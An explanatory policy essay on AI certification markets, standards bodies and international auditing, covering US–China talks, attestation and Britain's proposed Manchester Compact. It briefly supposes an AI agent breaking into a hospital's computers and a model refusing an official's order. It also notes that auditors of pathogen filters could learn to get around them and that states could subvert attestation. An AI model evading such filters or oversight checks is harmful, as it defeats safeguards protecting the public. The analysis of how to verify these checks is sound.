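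Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, gave their standards a meaningful review and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the process more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later.

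The Commission doesn't have to follow the suggestions, but it could do so through a standardisation request, the formal document in which it asks for standards. The request for AI already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved smaller companies and civil society. Most of the AI standards are still unfinished, so the Commission could still ask them to add a public list of members' employers and, for consultants, their main clients. This would largely settle the argument over the 55 per cent.

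### Who sells AI assurance

Companies that need to show they meet a standard can turn to many kinds of assessor. In November 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms were supplying AI assurance in the UK, including 84 that specialised in it. Only some of these firms offer certification, while others sell testing software, advice or training.

| Seller | What the Seoul company could buy | Who sets the requirements |
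|---|---|---|
| Accredited certification body | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | ISO and IEC |
| Accounting firm | A signed opinion on a claim the company makes | A published standard, or the company itself |
| IEEE's CertifAIEd programme | A certificate for its CV-screening system | IEEE |
| Scheme linked to insurance | A certificate that helps it get cover | Often the scheme's owner |

Adding up national lists of certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 would count BSI three times, because it holds accreditations from three countries. Counts of certificates can also mislead, because one certificate may cover a single office and another a worldwide group. The older standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27001, gives some idea of how such a market can grow. ISO's surveys counted 5,797 certificates at the end of 2006, about a year after publication, and 71,549 at the end of 2022. If certification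 for AI management grows similarly, certifiers have good reason to compete hard for customers now.

Accounting firms have long experience of checking companies' claims, and many large companies already employ them. They offer two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance" they gather enough evidence to state that a claim is correct, while for "limited assurance" they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest it was wrong. They can give either level of assurance on a claim that the Seoul company follows its own bias policy, even if that policy is weak.

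In IEEE's programme, assessors examine particular AI systems more closely, using criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE both writes the criteria and runs the programme, whereas ISO leaves certification to others. IEEE can therefore more easily correct a criterion that assessors find unworkable, but it also has an interest in setting criteria that enough customers can meet.

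Insurers have begun to take part because they need to know how risky an AI system is before they set a price. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, with audits and insurance.

### When certifiers compete on rigour

Car owners want a garage to find any fault in their brakes, but they may hope for a lenient emissions test, since other people breathe most of the fumes. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages and found that competition made the tests more lenient. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

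A company that fears a costly failure of its AI system wants an auditor who will find faults before they cause one, but a company that only needs a certificate to satisfy a customer's purchasing department has more reason to look for an easy pass.

Customers can change this if they can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Suppose a strict audit of the CV-screening system costs €8,000 a year more than a lenient one. Thirty employers use the system, and each would pay an extra €500 a year if it knew that the strict auditor had approved the system. If all thirty can tell the difference, the Seoul company earns an extra €15,000 a year, which more than covers the cost of the stricter audit. If only ten can, it earns an extra €5,000 and is better off with the lenient auditor.

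A certifier's fame is not a reliable sign of quality, since TÜV Rheinland was well known when it certified PIP's implants. It would be more useful for certifiers to publish how long their audits took, what faults they found and how many companies they refused. These figures would need careful interpretation, since a certifier may refuse many companies only because it attracts badly run ones. Accreditation bodies could also extend proficiency testing to certifiers, using company files with planted faults, and publish the scores.

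An insurer can reward a company for choosing a rigorous audit even if no customer notices the rigour. If a policy pays up to €1 million and a strict audit lowers the annual chance of a full claim from 3 to 1 per cent, the insurer's expected costs fall by €20,000 a year. It could take €12,000 off the annual premium and still gain. The Seoul company would then choose the strict auditor to save money.

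However, the insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay for. Rejected applicants rarely learn enough to sue, so the insurer has little reason to pay for a thorough search for bias. It also gains little from preventing losses above the policy's limit. If an AI system could cause €50 million of harm, an insurer that covers €1 million bears only 2 per cent of it. An insurer that also owns the certification scheme may be tempted to approve doubtful customers to sell more policies.

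### What certification costs small firms

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. A study the Commission ordered estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain.

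Large companies can spread that cost over more products. By the lowest of these estimates, a company that starts from nothing and sells one system would pay €202,000 before maintenance. If it sold twenty systems, it would pay €373,000, or less than €19,000 for each.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a larger company usually needs a more elaborate quality management system. Many firms also have one already, for example because they make medical devices. The figures predate EN 18286 and the simplified rules for smaller companies. The AI Act lets firms adapt their quality management to their size, and it requires notified bodies to charge small firms less for assessing their products.

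Certification can help small firms too. An employer in Munich that has never heard of the Seoul company may refuse to buy from it without a certificate, but may trust Microsoft without one. A certificate could also save the company from answering a separate questionnaire for each customer. If thirty customers each send one a year, and each takes 20 hours to complete, the company spends 600 hours a year answering them, or about a third of one employee's time.

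How much a certificate helps depends partly on what the standard requires, and large companies sometimes want it to require more. A vendor with twenty systems may gain from an expensive procedure if it can afford the cost and a smaller competitor can't. When the vendor's delegate to a standards committee argues for stricter paperwork, the other members should ask how much it would cost a company with one product and whether it would catch any faults.

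## What states with different values could agree to certify

Governments may be able to agree on audits for different reasons, just as two members of a standards committee can vote for the same clause for different reasons. A software vendor may want logs so that it can defend itself in court, while a trade union may want them so that rejected applicants can sue. The argument that governments can agree in this way assumes that states share some fears about AI, that they can accept the same check for different reasons, and that a state can accept a check without accepting another state's laws.

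### Three premises and the objections to them

There is good evidence that rival states share some fears. China's rules for chatbots mention models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, and the White House accord also covers biological threats. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents and found overlapping concerns, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed in May 2026 how to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models.

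However, each state may fear the other more than it fears AI. In an interview during the same talks, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. If a thorough test delays a model by two months, a government afraid of falling behind may skip the test. Each country might do best if its rival tests carefully and it does not. This makes the problem harder than choosing between two standards, where neither country gained by breaking an agreement.

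The objection is weaker when the danger comes from third parties. If Chinese models refuse to help terrorists, the United States benefits whether or not American models have the same safeguards, and China benefits from American safeguards too. Rival states therefore have the most reason to begin by certifying safeguards against this kind of misuse.

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, two judges may disagree about why the state punishes people and still agree that a sentence is too long. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, a group that included researchers in Cambridge and Beijing, made a similar case for AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that countries can cooperate on practical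 matters without agreeing on principles, and that misunderstanding and mistrust often hinder cooperation more than real differences in values do. One of their remedies was better translations, but these will not remove mistrust that comes from a deliberate policy, such as the restrictions the United States placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, two years after the paper was published.

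States that agree on a check for different reasons can also disagree later about how to apply it to a new case. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for humans to keep control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Suppose an auditor tests whether a model obeys people, and the model refuses an official's order to delete news reports about a flood. One government might conclude that humans had lost control of the model, and another that the model had behaved well.

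Governments can avoid such disputes by narrowing the check. They could require that a model stop working within 30 seconds of its operator pressing a button. Both governments could accept that test, but they would learn much less from it about human control than they wanted to.

A government can already use a foreign laboratory's figures while applying its own limit, and accreditation bodies recognise one another without any change in the law. But recognition can lend credibility to work that the recognising state dislikes. Suppose a European regulator recognised a Chinese laboratory for its tests of chatbots' accuracy. The laboratory could advertise that recognition in China, where it might also check whether chatbots refuse political questions. A regulator can reduce this risk by recognising a laboratory only for named tests and by asking for measurements instead of a pass-or-fail verdict.

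### Methods, assessors and thresholds

Governments can agree on terms and test methods, so that laboratories in different countries measure the same thing. They can also agree on which assessors are competent, or on a pass threshold, so that a product that passes in one country also passes in another. They may agree on one of these without the others.

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) draw on experience in other industries to recommend settling definitions and measurements early. One of their cases is nanotechnology. In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of nanomaterials that depended on what share of the particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres, but laboratories had no reliable routine method for measuring that share. The NanoDefine project then spent four years developing methods. Governments could make the same mistake with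 AI by agreeing to forbid "serious bias" or "loss of control" before anyone can measure either.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far agreement could go in four cases.

| Test case | Terms and test methods | Assessors' competence | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Mostly possible | Hard, because assessors need secret knowledge | Possible as a common minimum |
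| Fairness in hiring | Possible for the calculation, but not for the choice of groups | Possible | Unlikely |
| Police facial recognition | Possible for accuracy | Possible for accuracy | Possible for accuracy, but not for permitted uses |
| Political content | Possible for counting refusals | Possible, but of little use | Out of reach |

**Biological weapons.** Almost every government wants to keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands. Laboratories could agree on how to run trials with volunteers, and could share the harmless tasks used in them. Agreeing on the threshold for requiring safeguards is harder, even for governments with the same values, because they may disagree about how many people would try to make a weapon. They could still agree on a minimum standard, such as requiring safeguards if a model raised volunteers' success rate by 15 percentage points, with each government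 free to require them at 5.

It is much harder for states to agree on which assessors are competent. A good assessor needs to know at which steps beginners usually fail when making a pathogen. A government that told a rival's laboratory which steps it worries about most would reveal part of its own defences.

Any laboratory can test a hiring system by dividing one group's selection rate by another's, but governments care about different groups. An Indian regulator may ask about caste, and a Chinese one about household registration, which ties people to their home region. France restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. A laboratory could use invented CVs, which are easy to produce, to test for every characteristic that any participating government cares about, and each government could use the figures it wanted.

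A common threshold is unlikely to last even if governments agree on one. The ratio of 0.8 comes from American federal guidelines of 1978. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, the kind of discrimination the ratio helps detect. A treaty based on the American threshold could have lost American support after one election.

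Countries can share methods for testing facial recognition while disagreeing about almost everything else. The US standards agency, NIST, tests face-recognition software from many countries, including China and Russia, on the same sets of photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. Some algorithms developed in Asia did not have the large gap in false matches between East Asian and white faces that was common in algorithms from elsewhere.

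In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on a trade blacklist over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in China. NIST had tested software from all three companies. The government objected to how China used the technology, so it had no need to dispute NIST's measurements.

Suppose police scan 100,000 faces a day at a railway station with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, and the system correctly identifies two wanted people. It raises 12 alerts, of which 10 are wrong. A German and a Chinese laboratory could both confirm these figures, and their governments could agree on a maximum false-alarm rate. But EU law bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for missing people. Better accuracy does not lift that ban, and it can make persecution easier.

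**Political content.** A Chinese provider has to show that its chatbot refuses at least 95 per cent of forbidden test questions. US federal agencies are supposed to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, under an order that Trump signed in July 2025. Suppose a laboratory asks a chatbot 500 questions about Chinese politics and it refuses 470, or 94 per cent. The chatbot would narrowly fail the Chinese test, and an American agency could treat the same result as evidence of censorship. An agreed method of counting refusals would help buyers compare chatbots, but a shared certificate would be worthless because the two governments want opposite results.

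### Auditing across a security rivalry

Governments' aims are most alike on biological weapons, but this is also where they are least willing to show one another the evidence. Suppose a Chinese auditor wants to check whether an American developer's filters block requests about pathogens. To do this properly, the auditor needs to know how the filters work, and could use that knowledge to get around them. An American auditor would be less of a risk, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the result. Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese model.

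The United States and China each have grounds for suspicion. In July, former US officials argued that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This gives Washington a reason to talk, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Shortly before a Chinese internet conference in November, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

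Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined the risks of joint research between rival states in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether it might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Rivals could therefore work together on methods for checking models before either lets the other check one of its own.

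A clean report is much more informative when the auditor is credible. Suppose Beijing thinks an American model has a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that any auditor would clear 95 per cent of safe models. If an American auditor under political pressure would also clear 80 per cent of unsafe models, a clean report lowers Beijing's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If a joint team would clear just 20 per cent of unsafe models, the same report lowers it to about 8 per cent.

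#### Joint teams

Britain has tried something close to a joint team. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff examined its telecoms equipment for security flaws. Huawei employed the staff, but they had British security clearance, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw their work. They found serious faults, which the board published. But in 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not fully confirm that the source code they had examined was the code running in the equipment.

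In 2020 the British government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had threatened Huawei's supply of chips, which would have forced the company to change its products. The audit could find faults in the equipment but could not resolve the political dispute.

In a joint team for AI, the host country's staff could operate all the computers, so that foreign members never handled the model. Suppose the hosts run 200 tests in private and hand over the results. The foreign members then pick 40 of the tests at random and watch the hosts repeat them. If the hosts have falsified 10 of the 200 results, the sample has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The foreign members would learn how the model answered 40 requests, which is far less than they could learn from free access. They would still need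 a way to confirm that the hosts had used the right model.

#### Neutral sites

A neutral country could host the tests instead. In 2018 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business partners could examine its source code. The United States still banned sales of Kaspersky's software in 2024. American officials worried about what the Russian government could order the company to do later, perhaps through a software update, and a review of existing code could not rule that out.

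A frontier AI developer would also object to a neutral site because it would have to send a copy of its most valuable model abroad, where either rival, or the host, might steal it. Sending an older or weaker model would be safer, but testers would learn little about the one the developer actually uses. Neutral sites are therefore better suited to models that anyone can already download.

#### Cryptographic attestation

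Cryptographic attestation could help with the problem Huawei's examiners faced. A chip's maker installs a secret key in it. When a model starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and signs the fingerprint with the key. An auditor abroad can compare this with the fingerprint of the model the laboratory tested. If the two match and nobody has tampered with the chip, the same model is running, and the auditor did not need to see its weights.

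Tampering is a serious worry when a state runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Fifteen had technical foundations that major companies already use, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Such a state could subvert the attestation or lie about which model it was using. The ratings depend largely on one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

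A 2025 attack called TEE.fail provides practical evidence for the same concern. It extracted attestation keys from modern server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a government can easily get in its own country.

The two sides would also have to agree on whose chips to trust. Beijing is unlikely to rely on keys installed by Nvidia, or Washington on keys installed by Huawei. Ansari notes that states with an agreement could set up a shared certification authority, but people from both sides would still have to watch how it handled the keys. Attestation can't reveal a model that a state runs on undeclared machines. For now, attestation is more useful between companies or friendly governments, and rivals would do better to start with joint teams that repeat a random sample of tests.

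### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system that would keep foreign inspectors out of most laboratories. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how states oversee AI, examine each state's arrangements and certify the state, while the state's own regulator would regulate its companies.

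Certified states would ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified state was used in the goods or their supply chains. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states. The proposal focuses on frontier models and leaves out military and intelligence systems, because its authors expected progress on those to be slower. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow such rules.

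Suppose South Korea lost its certification because its regulator never inspected anyone. The maker of the CV-screening system could no longer sell it to the employer in Munich. The company would have a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator, but it would also lose business no matter how careful it had been.

#### Aviation, shipping and finance

The proposal draws on three existing organisations, and both the United States and China belong to all of them.

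The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well states supervise aviation. If a state's requirements meet those standards, other states must recognise its certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly. ICAO cannot enforce its standards itself, but its members can restrict flights from countries with weak oversight. When the American regulator downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States for more than two years.

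A good regulator can still approve a bad product. Other countries had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators reviewed it themselves before letting it fly again. An agreement on AI would need to give states a similar right to quickly suspend recognition of each other's certificates.

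In shipping, the International Maritime Organization sets the rules, and the state whose flag a ship flies has to enforce them. Shipowners can choose a flag, so some register in countries with a reputation for leniency. Ports respond by inspecting foreign ships and detaining unsafe ones. An AI developer might also move to a lenient country, but other countries would find it harder to inspect a model that arrives over the internet than a ship that arrives in port.

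The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its evaluators judge both a country's laws and how well its system works in practice, and it publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Its "grey list" does not by itself require other countries to impose sanctions, but Kida and Paetzold estimated in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) that being put on it reduced the flow of capital into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

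#### Why states might join

Trager and colleagues expect access to markets to be the main incentive to join. That incentive is stronger when more countries have already joined. Suppose a country exports €10 billion of AI-related goods a year and loses 25 cents of income for every euro of lost sales. Suppose also that leaving AI unregulated saves its companies €1 billion a year. If certified states buy a fifth of its exports, exclusion costs it €0.5 billion a year, and it will stay out. If they buy three-fifths, exclusion costs €1.5 billion, and it is better off joining.

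International bans often fail because each country hopes that others will enforce them. Under the proposal, a state could lose its certificate if its laws did not include the import and export restrictions. States could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. Poorer countries could have the new organisation monitor companies for them, which would cost less than building their own expert regulator. They would also get help obtaining safe AI technology.

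#### Objections

Enforcement would be difficult because AI leaves few traces in many of the goods it helps to make. A customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car door whether its designer used a model from an uncertified country. Open models are even harder to control because anyone can download and adapt them. Microsoft has offered its customers DeepSeek's R1 model, so a buyer can use a Chinese model without dealing with a Chinese company.

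It would be even harder to punish a powerful country. An organisation that refused to certify the United States or China would be asking its members to cut themselves off from much of the world's AI. The members might prefer to weaken the standard, and automatic enforcement does not help if nobody is willing to withdraw the certificate.

Trade law is a less serious obstacle than it first appears. A similar dispute arose when the United States banned shrimp from countries unless it had certified that their fishing rules protected sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, negotiated seriously with only some of them, and shut out shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if the boats came from an uncertified country. In 2001 the Appellate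 Body upheld a more flexible version, which accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective.

An import ban for AI would therefore have a better chance of surviving a WTO challenge if it accepted different laws that achieve comparable results and gave every country the same opportunity to join. It would be most vulnerable if it punished careful companies for their government's failings. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, so the maker of the CV-screening system might have different legal arguments than a robot maker.

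Exclusion is a political problem as well as a legal one. FATF has about forty members but expects far more countries to follow its standards, including many that had no vote on them. Trager and colleagues propose giving states without frontier developers seats on the new organisation's board. They also accept that the organisation may have to start with a small group, which would probably write the first standards to suit itself.

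China might see the export restrictions as an international version of the American controls it already faces. The offer would appeal to Beijing if certification gave it access to the best chips, but Washington shows no sign of agreeing to that. In November Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

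The proposal also depends on an agreement that does not yet exist, because Trager and colleagues envisage using the system once states have reached enough consensus on minimum standards. The system would be a good way to enforce a shared limit on AI help with biological weapons, if states ever agree on one, but it can't make them agree on a limit on unfairness in hiring.

### The talks between the United States and China

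China and the United States began by exchanging information. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

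On 10 November, before travelling to Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China expected to use the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), on the same website, adds that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

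Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes. Afterwards Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said a human must take part before any major military operation, but did not explain how either country could check the other's compliance. An auditor would have to examine some of each government's most secret systems.

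The planned exchange on testing falls under the first level of agreement, on methods, and is modest even at that level, because engineers can describe good practice to one another without adopting a common test. Neither government has publicly promised to run the other's tests, accept its assessors, hand over results or delay a model that fails. The exchange could still be useful if each side explained how it writes test questions, grades the answers and checks whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

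The incident channel is also incomplete. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, it was still unclear what kind of incident would require a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing might describe the break-in as an ordinary crime and send no warning. The agreement as announced would give Washington no independent way to find out what had happened.

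Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use it for a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

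Like the White House accord, the proposal for independent checks leaves the main decisions open. The statement does not specify who would choose the experts, what access they would have, whether they could publish their findings or what would happen if a developer failed the checks.

Some of this may become clearer soon, because the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. That could help countries without their own testers, though a Chinese developer would be as wary of British government testers as an American developer would be of Chinese ones.

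The G20 is a promising place to discuss common tests because its members include the United States, China, India and the European Union. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States could therefore block any text that Trump regarded as global regulation, or accept one so general that American companies would not have to change anything.

Britain has not bound itself either. It plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Having no national rules to defend may help it negotiate, but it also has no working system of compulsory checks that it could ask others to copy. A developer in London can still refuse an independent evaluation of its model, and the Manchester Compact would change that only if a government later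 wrote the promise into law.
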